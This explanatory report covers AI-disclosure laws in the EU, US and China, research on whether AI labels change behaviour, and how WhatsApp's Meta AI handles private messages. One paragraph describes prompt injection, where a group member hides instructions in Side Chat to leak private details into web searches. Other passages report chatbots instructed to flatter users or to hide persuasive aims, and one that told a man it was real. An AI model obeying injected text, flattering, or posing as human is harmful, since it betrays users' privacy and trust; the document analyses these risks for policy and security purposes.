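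Under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, providers don't have to tell people they are interacting with AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The Commission says a provider cannot rely on this exception if its system is open to a general public that includes vulnerable people for whom the system's nature is less obvious. On that reading, the exception would almost never apply to consumer products. A company could object that this goes further than the Act, since most people who open a chat called "Meta AI" can presumably tell what it is. The Court of Justice could decide that the average user's view matters more.

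The disagreement makes little practical difference to the Meta AI chat, because WhatsApp already shows a notice there and a notice is easy to provide. It matters much more for AI voices on the telephone and AI characters with human faces, where companies may prefer not to mention AI.

### What AI agents must disclose

An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as making bookings, handling correspondence or buying things. It may contact people who never chose to use AI. If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the person who answers is interacting with AI and is entitled to know that.

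The European Commission expects AI agents to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact, and in that case they should build it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human. At important moments, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back, an agent should also remind the person who gave it the task that it is AI. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with electronic credentials, including those in the EU's planned digital identity wallets.

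The restaurant employee therefore learns more than Article 50(1) plainly requires, since its text covers only the fact that a person is interacting with AI. The Commission's reason for the addition is that people need to know who is accountable for what an agent does. This makes sense, because an employee who is told only "I am an AI" doesn't know whose booking to cancel. However, the guidelines are not binding, so a provider could argue in court that it only has to disclose that its agent is an AI.

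### Who enforces the rule inside large platforms

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, enforce most of Article 50. The largest embedded assistants fall to the AI Office instead. The EU changed the division of work in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It makes the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for two groups of systems:

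- systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model
- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms

WhatsApp is designated a very large online platform only because Channels, its broadcasting feature, passed the threshold of 45 million EU users. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) states that private messaging remains outside the definition of an online platform. It is therefore arguable whether an assistant in the chat list is built into the platform or into the messaging service. This hardly matters for Meta AI, because Meta makes both the assistant and its model, and that alone puts the assistant under the AI Office's supervision.

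It would matter for an assistant that runs on another company's model. Snapchat's My AI uses OpenAI's technology, so the AI Office is responsible for it only because Snapchat is a very large platform. A standalone chatbot can be on the list too. The Commission has added ChatGPT, according to Kreab's *EU Insight 04 September 2026* (2026), a consultancy newsletter.

Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rule can complain. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office must reply within four months. The Office can demand documents, inspect premises and accept binding commitments from a company.

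A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion. A company that ignores certain orders may also have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to the amended Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's online legal database. For the same company, that would be almost €14 million a day. Authorities must take into account how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

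### American state laws

By the end of 2025, Congress had passed no general law requiring chatbots to identify themselves. Several states had, starting with California.

California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act took effect in July 2019, before the current generation of chatbots. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, but the law does not itself require a notice, and the state would have to prove intent to mislead. The ban covers bots on any public-facing website or app, not only on what the act calls an "online platform", which must have at least 10 million monthly American visitors.

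Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI if a consumer asked. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, had to disclose it without being asked. In 2025 the legislature narrowed both duties. Consumers now have to make a clear and unambiguous request, and professionals have to disclose AI unprompted only in high-risk interactions, such as those that involve sensitive data and advice on health, money or legal matters. A business that discloses its AI clearly at the start and throughout an interaction is protected from penalties. A separate 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks.

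Maine's law, in force since September 2025, applies when a business uses a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human being. The business must then tell the consumer clearly that they are not. The business's intent does not matter, which makes the law simpler and easier to enforce than California's 2019 law.

New York and California have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. New York's has applied since November 2025 and requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while the interaction continues. California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. Adults must get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Users the operator knows are minors must get a reminder and a suggestion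 to take a break at least every three hours. Both laws exclude bots that only provide customer service.

| Law | What triggers the notice | Repeated? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 | Intention to mislead someone in order to win a sale or a vote | No | Up to $2,500 per violation, through the state's unfair competition law |
| Utah, 2024, amended 2025 | A clear request; or high-risk advice from a licensed professional | Not required, but disclosure throughout gives protection | Up to $2,500 per violation |
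| Maine, 2025 | A reasonable consumer could think the bot is human | No | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation |
| New York companion law, 2025 | Start of an interaction with an AI companion | Every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243, 2026 | A reasonable person could think the companion is human; or the user is a known minor | Every three hours for known minors | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

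Few people would see a three-hour reminder. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would get one notice a day in New York and no reminder, despite spending 14 hours a week with it. A weekly total might be a better trigger for people who use a companion heavily in short sessions.

At the federal level, the GUARD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require every chatbot to disclose that it is AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. But an executive order that President Trump signed that December told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and singled out laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so companies have to comply with them unless a court rules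 otherwise.

### China's labels and reminders

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must put a visible label on certain kinds of generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. In a conversation, the visible label can be a notice in the text or beside it. Platforms must also check uploads for signs that AI made them and label any that show such signs, so content can be labelled even after it leaves the chat that produced it.

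In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on human-like AI services that offer emotional interaction. Providers would have to tell users clearly that they are talking to AI, and remind them with pop-ups at first use, at each new login and when they show signs of depending on it too much. After two hours of continuous use, providers would have to show a pop-up suggesting a break. Services offering emotional companionship would also have to make it easy to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to.

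### Three cases

The message that WhatsApp shows before a user's first question to Meta AI probably meets Article 50(1), as long as it is clear enough for children and older people and reminders appear when a conversation turns to a subject such as health.

It is less clear whether other group members must be told. The European Commission excludes people who see AI output only because another person passes it on, but in a WhatsApp group Meta AI posts its own reply. If the woman with the medicines answers it with a question of her own, she is interacting with the assistant for the first time, and the nephew's earlier notice does not count for her. If she only reads the reply, it is unclear whether she has interacted with it at all. A visible AI label on every reply in a group would avoid the problem.

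Most of the American laws add little here. Meta does not hide that the assistant is AI, so California's 2019 law and Maine's law would hardly apply. Whether a general assistant counts as a companion is debatable, since people use it for recipes and for company. New York's companion law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency.

**A business's AI agent in the same app.** Suppose a customer writes to a furniture shop on WhatsApp about a late delivery, and an AI agent replies under the shop's name. The customer meant to reach a business and sees no obvious sign of AI. If Meta supplies the agent, Meta is the provider and must ensure that the customer is told at the start that they are talking to an AI. If the shop developed its own agent, the shop has this duty, and a national authority rather than the AI Office might be responsible for enforcing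 it. A line on the shop's profile saying it "may use AI" would not be enough.

If an employee properly reviews each answer and sends it, the shop doesn't have to mention AI. The European Commission says that the possibility of human review alone does not remove the duty to disclose. A shop whose staff approve hundreds of answers an hour without reading them would have a weak case for not mentioning AI.

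Maine's law fits this situation best among American laws, because a reasonable customer could easily think an employee had replied. In Utah, the agent would have to disclose that it is AI if the customer clearly asked. California's 2019 law would apply only if the shop concealed the bot to deceive the customer into buying something, which is unlikely in a conversation about a late delivery.

Some AI characters are presented as people. An early example is the Meta chatbot that posed as a parent in a Facebook group. A character that an app gives a human name, photograph and life story creates the same risk of deception in private chats. Almost every disclosure law applies to these characters. In the EU, the provider must disclose the AI at the start, and the Commission expects reminders where users may become emotionally attached. The character cannot keep pretending to be human if someone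 asks.

An AI assistant's picture or voice may also need a label if it counts as a deepfake. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deepfake must closely resemble someone or something that exists or could plausibly exist, and must falsely appear authentic. A realistic photograph of an invented woman could therefore qualify. The company using the picture would have to label it visibly, although evidently fictional or artistic works need only a discreet disclosure. A private individual who makes such a picture for personal use has no duty under the Act.

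New York's companion law would require a notice and reminders if the AI character sustained a relationship by remembering earlier conversations and asking about the user's feelings. California's SB 243 would require a notice because a reasonable person could think the character was human. If the character appeared in an advertisement, a separate New York law, signed in December 2025, would require the advertiser to disclose the "synthetic performer".

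| Law | Meta AI in WhatsApp | Business's AI agent | AI character presented as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50(1) | Notice at first use; unclear for group members who only read | Notice at the start, unless staff properly review and send replies | Notice, reminders and disclosure when asked |
| California, 2019 | Unlikely to apply | Only if the business hides the bot to deceive customers into buying | Only if it deceives people for sales or votes |
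| Utah | Perhaps, if asked | If asked; unprompted for high-risk professional advice | If asked, in a consumer transaction |
| Maine | Unlikely to apply | Notice if customers could think it is human | Notice, if a business uses it to deal with consumers |
| New York companion law | Debatable | Excluded if only for customer service | Daily notice and three-hour reminders |
| California SB 243 | Debatable; notice only if misleading | Excluded if only for customer service | Notice; three-hour reminders for known minors |

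The laws are strictest about the character, the most deceptive of the three, and do least about Meta AI, which discloses that it is an AI. That order makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, but it does not address the complaint WhatsApp users actually made in 2025, that they could not remove the assistant.

### A right to be told, but not to refuse

None of these laws gives people a general right to refuse an AI feature and keep using the product. In *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, the law firm Paul, Weiss similarly describes Article 50 as requiring transparency about AI rather than restricting it. WhatsApp could clearly notify every user in their own language and still comply without offering an off switch. The furniture shop could tell customers that AI is answering and offer no way to reach an employee.

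There are good reasons to limit these laws to disclosure. They mainly target deception, which a notice addresses without dictating product design. A right to refuse AI would also be harder to draft, because lawmakers would have to decide whether it covered spelling checkers, spam filters and search rankings, all of which may use AI and some of which a service cannot easily do without.

A notice can also give people a real choice if they can leave without losing anything. A person who opens Meta AI by mistake, reads that it is AI and closes the chat has in effect refused it. But people may not read such notices or act on them.

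Leaving is harder when the AI comes with something else that the person needs. The furniture shop's customer can leave only by giving up on the delivery. A member of a family group who objects to Meta AI's replies may have to leave the group if the others want to keep the assistant. Article 50(1) requires a notice only when someone starts to interact, so people get no chance to refuse the blue circle itself.

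China's draft measures come closest to a right of refusal, since they would guarantee users a way to exit an emotional companion service. This would protect someone who wants to end a conversation, but it would not remove an assistant from an app.

The European Commission says that complying with Article 50 does not make an AI system lawful in other respects. Data protection law requires its own notices about personal data, which serve a different purpose. EU consumer law may also require a company to tell customers, before they sign a contract, that a service depends on AI, even if that is obvious. These duties add to what people must be told, but a right to refuse would have to specify what people can do, such as turn off the feature or ask for a human.

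## Does telling people that they are talking to AI change what they do?

Telling people that they are talking to AI changes their behaviour most when they would otherwise think it was a person, as on a sales call. When people already know that they are chatting with AI, the notice that Article 50(1) requires seems to make little difference to how much the AI influences them. Researchers have seen larger effects from notices that reveal what the AI is trying to do.

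### Bots on the telephone

The best-known result predates ChatGPT. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers. When the bot disclosed that it was a chatbot before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had used AI before.

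*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a newer field experiment that found a much smaller loss. A voice bot for YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, called 11,000 drivers. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a bot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. A driver looking for work has more reason to stay on the line than a customer who never asked for a sales call, so the smaller loss does not prove that people have grown used to bots.

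Xu and colleagues also gave the bot interjections and filler words. Drivers talked to it for longer and were more willing to accept an order, and results improved even when the bot disclosed that it was a machine. A company that complies with a disclosure law could therefore make the voice sound more human and win back much of what it lost by disclosing.

### Labels and persuasion

For written arguments, an AI label seems to matter much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages changed people's support by an average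 of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The average change differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label (95% CI: −1.73 to 1.96).

Of the participants who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so participants did not simply ignore it. The label was also new information for most of them, because only 31% of the people who saw no label thought that AI had written the message. However, older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

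Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a live conversation in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 British adults exchange two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the notices differed:

| What participants saw | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
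|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same badge, plus the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion and to hide that aim | 6.3 points |

The plain AI notice failed even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. It probably failed because 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a notice, knew they were talking to a chatbot.

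This experiment therefore cannot show whether a notice helps the few people who do not know they are talking to AI. If 2% of participants were unaware and the notice made them immune to persuasion, the average persuasive effect would have fallen by only about 0.25 points, and the researchers could rule out only effects larger than 3.7 points.

The fuller notice halved the chatbot's influence, but few campaigns would volunteer it. Participants who read it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The notice also depends on honest reporting, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. On WhatsApp, the nearest equivalent would be a shop's AI agent telling customers that the shop had instructed it to sell them an extended warranty.

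### Trust and reliance

People can trust an assistant less and still follow its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them even when they were wrong. A constant banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

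A more explicit banner warned that the chatbot might validate people even when they were wrong. It lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the measure, and made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. They remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The results rule out a large effect on how sure people were, but not a small one.

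Some experiments find that an AI label reduces trust, but they usually compare it with a label naming a human author. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants gave health information an average trust score of 3.67 when it was labelled as coming from AI and 3.80 when it was labelled as coming from a human, even though they trusted the texts that a model had actually written more than those by people (3.85 against 3.62).

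In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), trust averaged 3.69 for comments with a human label, 2.88 for those with an AI label and 2.71 for those with no label. Compared with no label, the human label raised trust, while the AI label made no significant difference. Disclosure laws do not make people label their own writing, so Gallegos and colleagues regard unlabelled text as the better comparison for judging such laws.

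Labels may have more effect when they are on summaries that companies add to pages people are already reading. Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran a nine-month experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-buying site (*When AI Disclosure Backfires*). Shoppers who saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses marked "AI-Generated" asked for a dealer appointment for 2.97% of the cars they looked at, compared with 2.51% when the same summary had no label. But they made 38 purchases, compared with 70 in the unlabelled group.

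The researchers think shoppers took both the praise and the criticism more seriously because they believed the AI had processed many reviews. Purchases were rare, so the second result is less certain. Still, a visible label influenced decisions about cars that cost about $62,000 on average.

More detailed notices about AI use can hurt the company that provides them. According to a research summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), readers checked sources more often when news articles carried detailed notices about AI use and human oversight. They also trusted the articles less and were less willing to subscribe, although they said they preferred the detailed version.

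### Do repeated reminders help people who are attached to a chatbot?

In a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius (University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee) and Celeste Campos-Castillo (Michigan State University) argued against relying on repeated reminders, such as those New York requires companion chatbots to give every three hours.

Such laws assume that people will depend less on a chatbot if they remember that it is not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that, in several studies, people in relationships with chatbots became attached even though they knew this. It adds that reminders could strengthen the attachment, because people often confide in a chatbot knowing it will not judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it.

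They also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users take comfort in a companion chatbot but are also sad that it is not human, which researchers call a "bittersweet paradox". Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, that a reminder could be dangerous for someone who feels they have nobody else. In the most extreme case, it might encourage suicidal thoughts about joining the chatbot in its own reality. The two researchers expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations, and want research on when companies should send or pause them.

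The evidence gives more support to doubts that reminders work than to fears that they cause harm. People become attached to AI companions even when they know they are talking to AI, but a reminder might still prompt someone to stop for the night. No trial appears to have tested how reminders affect dependence or distress in people who are attached to a companion.

Research on confiding also gives the argument mixed support. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which people talked about their feelings to what they believed was either a chatbot or a person. Trained humans wrote the replies in both cases, and the effects of opening up were similar. If belief matters so little, reminding people that a companion is artificial may not change the strength of the bond. The truck drivers in Xu and colleagues' experiment gave more information to the bot that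 sounded more human, the opposite of what Campos-Castillo would predict, though a dispatcher's questions are not very personal.

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with a character on Replika, a companion app. Before the chat, half read that the character had a "deep mind and emotion" and half that it was a program without either. People who read the first description were somewhat less sceptical about feeling in step with the character, but not about whether it could inspire or improve them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites an estimate that a relationship with an AI takes about a week of regular use to form, so a single session cannot test whether reminders weaken one.

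Supporters of reminders do not seem to have published a direct reply, but there is a case for telling people clearly and more than once that they are talking to AI. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) warn in *Disclosure by Design* that increasingly realistic language makes people less certain what they are talking to, and that those who do not realise it is AI may share sensitive information. Some people are also plainly deceived. Luria (2025) describes in *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real.

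Much of this disagreement arises because the claims concern different users. Laestadius limits hers to people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". An embedded assistant also reaches people who did not seek one out, and her argument does not cover them. A notice at the start and an honest answer whenever someone asks would protect them without interrupting lonely people every three hours.

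### Why people miss notices

People seldom read the terms they must accept to use a service. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Some 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. Everyone saw the terms of service, which should take 15 to 17 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed clauses about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency and giving up a first-born child as payment.

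In a later version with older adults, 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another body part, according to York University's *service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022). Participants in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* advised others to read privacy policies but rarely did so themselves.

A chatbot notice is much shorter than these terms, but people can still overlook it. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), 40 people on a research campus read news articles with notices about AI use. Although the group knew a lot about generative AI, six people said afterwards that they had missed or not read the notice in at least one session. The researchers excluded those six from their analysis. This is reasonable for measuring how a notice affects people who read it, but it overstates the effect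 the same notice would have in an app, where the users include people who miss it.

Notices also become less effective as people get used to them. *A label does not change behavior*, a newsletter article, mentions a 2026 study in which AI labels had significantly less influence on what people shared on social media after 18 days. Regular users surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked vague warnings such as "AI can make mistakes", which they mostly knew already. They preferred advice they could act on, such as "double-check for accuracy". Newer users may need the basic warning more often.

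Well-timed warnings may help more than repeated ones. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested an on-screen panel that raised privacy just as people were about to share something personal. Without the panel, eight of ten participants showed no sign of considering privacy, and none took steps to protect it. With the panel, participants paused to weigh the risk, and some took protective steps. The study was too small to show how large the effect would be.

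### What a label can add in WhatsApp

Most of these experiments tested notices under easier conditions than those in a messaging app. Participants were usually paid for a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr removed people who failed attention checks and made the others stay on the notice for at least ten seconds. A WhatsApp user sees the introductory message once, probably while trying to do something else, and may then use the assistant for years.

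The experiments also differ in how much new information a label gives people. A text without a named author could come from a person or a machine. In WhatsApp, the assistant's name already contains "AI", so another label in its chat window would give most people no new information. The null result from the live chatbot is therefore a better guide to Meta AI than the fall in sales on the telephone. The telephone result is more relevant to a shop's AI agent, which customers could easily mistake for an employee.

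A label can tell people that an assistant is AI more reliably than it can tell them the other three things they need to know about it. It could also briefly name the company that runs the assistant, although these experiments did not test that. But "AI-generated" above a reply in a family group chat would not tell anyone that Meta had received the question.

A label is too short to explain what happens to people's words, and people are unlikely to read a longer text. The privacy panel suggests that people take in this information better when they are about to send something. In a group, though, only the person who tags Meta AI would see a prompt shown at that point.

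Labels have been least effective at teaching people how much to rely on an answer. Even an explicit warning about flattery barely changed people's decisions. For the woman asking about her medicines, "check this combination with a pharmacist" would be more useful than "this is AI" because it tells her what to do next. Survey respondents say they prefer this kind of advice, but researchers have not yet tested whether it makes people check.

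## What happens to private messages when an assistant is added to the app?

WhatsApp still encrypts messages between people now that the app includes Meta AI, but when someone writes to the assistant, Meta receives the message. How much Meta learns depends on which AI feature a person uses and, in a group chat, on what other members do.

### Where the text goes

In an ordinary WhatsApp chat, the sender's phone scrambles each message before it leaves. WhatsApp's servers pass on the scrambled version, and only the recipient's phone holds the key that unscrambles it. Knodel and colleagues stress that this protection is stricter than people may assume, because nobody outside the conversation should be able to learn anything about a message's content, not even its first letter. By that standard, a summary or search query based on a message also needs protection, because it reveals something about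 the message.

Meta can read any question typed into Meta AI's own chat, and it keeps a copy. In March 2026, WhatsApp changed its privacy policy for Ireland so that using the chatbot also sends Meta troubleshooting logs and usage information, as Duong (2026) reports in *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot*. Meta already received the user's general location and details of their device and connection.

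When the nephew tags Meta AI in the family group, Meta receives his question about the two medicines, but not what his relatives say to each other afterwards unless they also address the assistant.

Messages to businesses are another exception. Many businesses use Meta's cloud services to store and answer customers' messages, so WhatsApp does not consider these chats end-to-end encrypted and shows a blue notice in them. The business may use what a customer writes for its own marketing, including advertising on Meta's apps.

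Summaries take a different route, in which the phone sends friends' messages to an isolated part of a computer in a Meta data centre. Meta says it cannot look into that part. The table shows what WhatsApp and Meta say about each route and whether it is blocked by Advanced Chat Privacy, the setting that restricts AI in a particular chat.

| What a person does | Who or what can read the text | Does Meta keep a copy? | Blocked by Advanced Chat Privacy? |
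|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to a friend | The people in the chat | No | No |
| Asks Meta AI in its own chat | The user and Meta | Yes | No |
| Tags Meta AI in a group | The group and Meta | Yes, of what the member sent | Yes |
| Asks for a summary of unread messages | The user and a model in the isolated environment | No | Yes |
| Uses Incognito Chat | The user and a model in the isolated environment | No | No |
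| Uses Side Chat | The user and a model in the isolated environment | No, but web searches go to Meta in readable form | Yes |

### How Private Processing works

WhatsApp's summaries, Incognito Chat and Side Chat all rely on Private Processing. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the company developed it because large models usually run on servers, where the provider can see what users send. Private Processing runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area that the computer's hardware isolates so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change its contents.

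The process has several steps, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026:

1. The phone obtains a credential proving that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp, without identifying the user.
2. It connects through a relay run by another company, currently Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. This makes it harder for Meta, or someone inside it, to direct a particular person's messages to a computer they have tampered with.
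3. Before sending any messages, the phone checks what software the isolated environment is running. The computer's processor signs a digital fingerprint of the software, and the phone checks for proof that Cloudflare, another outside company, has recorded it in a log. If the check fails, the phone does not connect.
4. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the isolated environment hold.
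5. One model writes the summary, and another checks that it meets Meta's standards.
6. The encrypted summary returns to the phone, and the system keeps neither the messages nor the summary.

To get a summary, the phone sends the text of the messages, the senders' display names, a random identifier and the user's country, according to an assessment by the security firm NCC Group (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*). The phone does not send photographs, recordings or messages that have already disappeared.

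Private Processing differs from end-to-end encryption between friends because a model reads the messages in plain text on Meta's computers. Meta acknowledges that it relies on "different technology which requires different security guarantees". A friend's message is safe from Meta as long as the secret keys stay on the phones, whereas a summary is safe only if AMD's and Nvidia's chips resist attack, Meta's software does what it should, and Meta does not collude with Fastly or Cloudflare.

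Knodel and colleagues prefer AI that runs on the user's own device. They think processing elsewhere may be compatible with end-to-end encryption, but only if no third party can see or use the content and the system uses it solely to answer that user's request.

### Incognito Chat and Side Chat

Meta announced Incognito Chat on 13 May 2026 to ease concerns about the sensitive things people tell its chatbot, according to Chan's (2026) *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*. It lets people ask Meta AI questions through Private Processing, and the conversation disappears when they close it. Because the system stores nothing, the phone has to resend the whole conversation with each new question. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* points out that the lack of records also makes the assistant harder to scrutinise.

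The user has to start an Incognito Chat, so the ordinary chat, which Meta can read, remains the default.

Incognito Chat has no access to a person's other conversations, but Side Chat does. Side Chat can explain a message, summarise recent ones or help write a reply, and only the person who opened it sees the exchange, according to WABetaInfo. When someone tags Meta AI in a chat, Meta receives the question, but the other members know about it. Side Chat is meant to keep their messages from Meta, but it does not show them that somebody has used it.

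Web search is an exception to the promise that nothing reaches Meta. If a question requires recent information, the model writes a search query based on the question and relevant parts of the conversation. The query leaves the isolated environment in plain text and goes to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta says it does not link queries to the user's identity and limits them to 100 characters each and five per question. Users can see the exact queries and turn web search off, but WABetaInfo reports that it is on by default in Side Chat.

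Five queries can contain up to 500 characters, enough for a name and a diagnosis. If someone uses Side Chat to ask whether a friend's new treatment has side effects, the query might contain only the drug's name, which would reveal little, but it could also include a detail that identifies the friend. By Knodel and colleagues' standard, even the drug's name is information about an encrypted message.

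Another security risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in text that it will read. Meta dismisses this risk in its list of threats on the grounds that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. But web search does send data out, and Meta says it limits the number of queries partly to reduce this risk. Side Chat reads messages written by other people, so a malicious group member might try to make the model put private details into a search. The search would go to Meta and a search company, not straight to the attacker, which limits what the attacker could gain.

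### What outside reviewers checked

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing before it released message summaries. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025. According to *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), Trail of Bits had six consultants working on its review in February 2025, and they found no indication that Meta could see users' data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards.

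In its review, Trail of Bits reported 28 issues, eight of them serious. Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Two of the serious issues were still only partly fixed when the final report came out in August 2025. NCC Group reported 21 issues, and Meta fixed 16 of them.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains some of the flaws. In one, the system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its fingerprint of the software, so a malicious Meta employee could have used them to run code that copied every message, and the phone would still have trusted the computer. In another, an attacker who had broken into the system once could have reused its proof of identity indefinitely to run a fake server. Meta fixed both flaws.

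NCC Group found that Meta itself was supplying phones with the keys meant to keep users anonymous, which could have let Meta identify individual users. Phones now get the keys from an outside company.

There were limits to what the reviewers checked:

- Trail of Bits did not test physical attacks on the computers, and did not review Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's log monitor or the chipmakers' own software.
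- Both firms studied message summaries as they worked in 2025. Incognito Chat and Side Chat came a year later.
- Meta updates the base software every week, so the reviews cannot vouch for the version running now.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the software from public code to confirm that it matched what Meta was running.

WABetaInfo cites the two audits as confirmation that the system behind Incognito Chat meets strong standards. The audits support the basic design, but they don't cover the web searches and conversation panels that Meta added later.

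Researchers can now inspect some of the software through Meta's public log and research programme. Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private, but it records a fingerprint of each so outsiders can tell when they change. Users can also turn on reports, which are off by default, that list what their phone sent to Private Processing. Few people could check the technical parts, but anyone could see whether the phone had sent messages they did not expect.

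Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users still have to trust Meta to guard its signing keys, not to put malicious behaviour into the closed-source parts, and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. The ordinary Meta AI chat requires much more trust, because Meta receives the question.

### The other people in the chat

A person can avoid the ordinary Meta AI chat and turn off web search, but other members of their groups can still use the assistant. Suppose a woman who never uses it belongs to a group of 20. If each of the other 19 members had a 5% chance of tagging it in a given month, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 62%. Most of the conversation would remain encrypted, but she could not control which parts Meta received.

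Privacy in a group has always depended on the other members, who can forward a message, photograph the screen or read a conversation aloud. Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp Privacy Review* gives the example of a friend who backs up their chats without end-to-end encryption, which leaves the messages you sent them vulnerable too. On this view, tagging Meta AI is one more way a friend might share your messages.

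The comparison is partly right, but tagging differs in two ways. Tagging takes only a few characters, so people may not think of it as passing on someone else's words. The company that receives the message also runs the app, and promises that it cannot read what friends write to each other.

These objections are weaker for Side Chat. If Private Processing works as Meta says, a member who asks for an explanation learns only about messages they could already read, and Meta learns nothing from the isolated environment. Some people may still not want a model to read what they wrote to a friend.

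WhatsApp partly accepts that objection. Side Chat does not work in chats with disappearing messages or in chats where someone has turned on Advanced Chat Privacy, even though Meta would not see the messages there. WABetaInfo points out that Private Processing would protect these messages just as well, and explains the restriction as respect for the choice of people who turned those settings on.

Advanced Chat Privacy is off until someone turns it on, and it cannot stop a member from typing a friend's message into the assistant's own chat.

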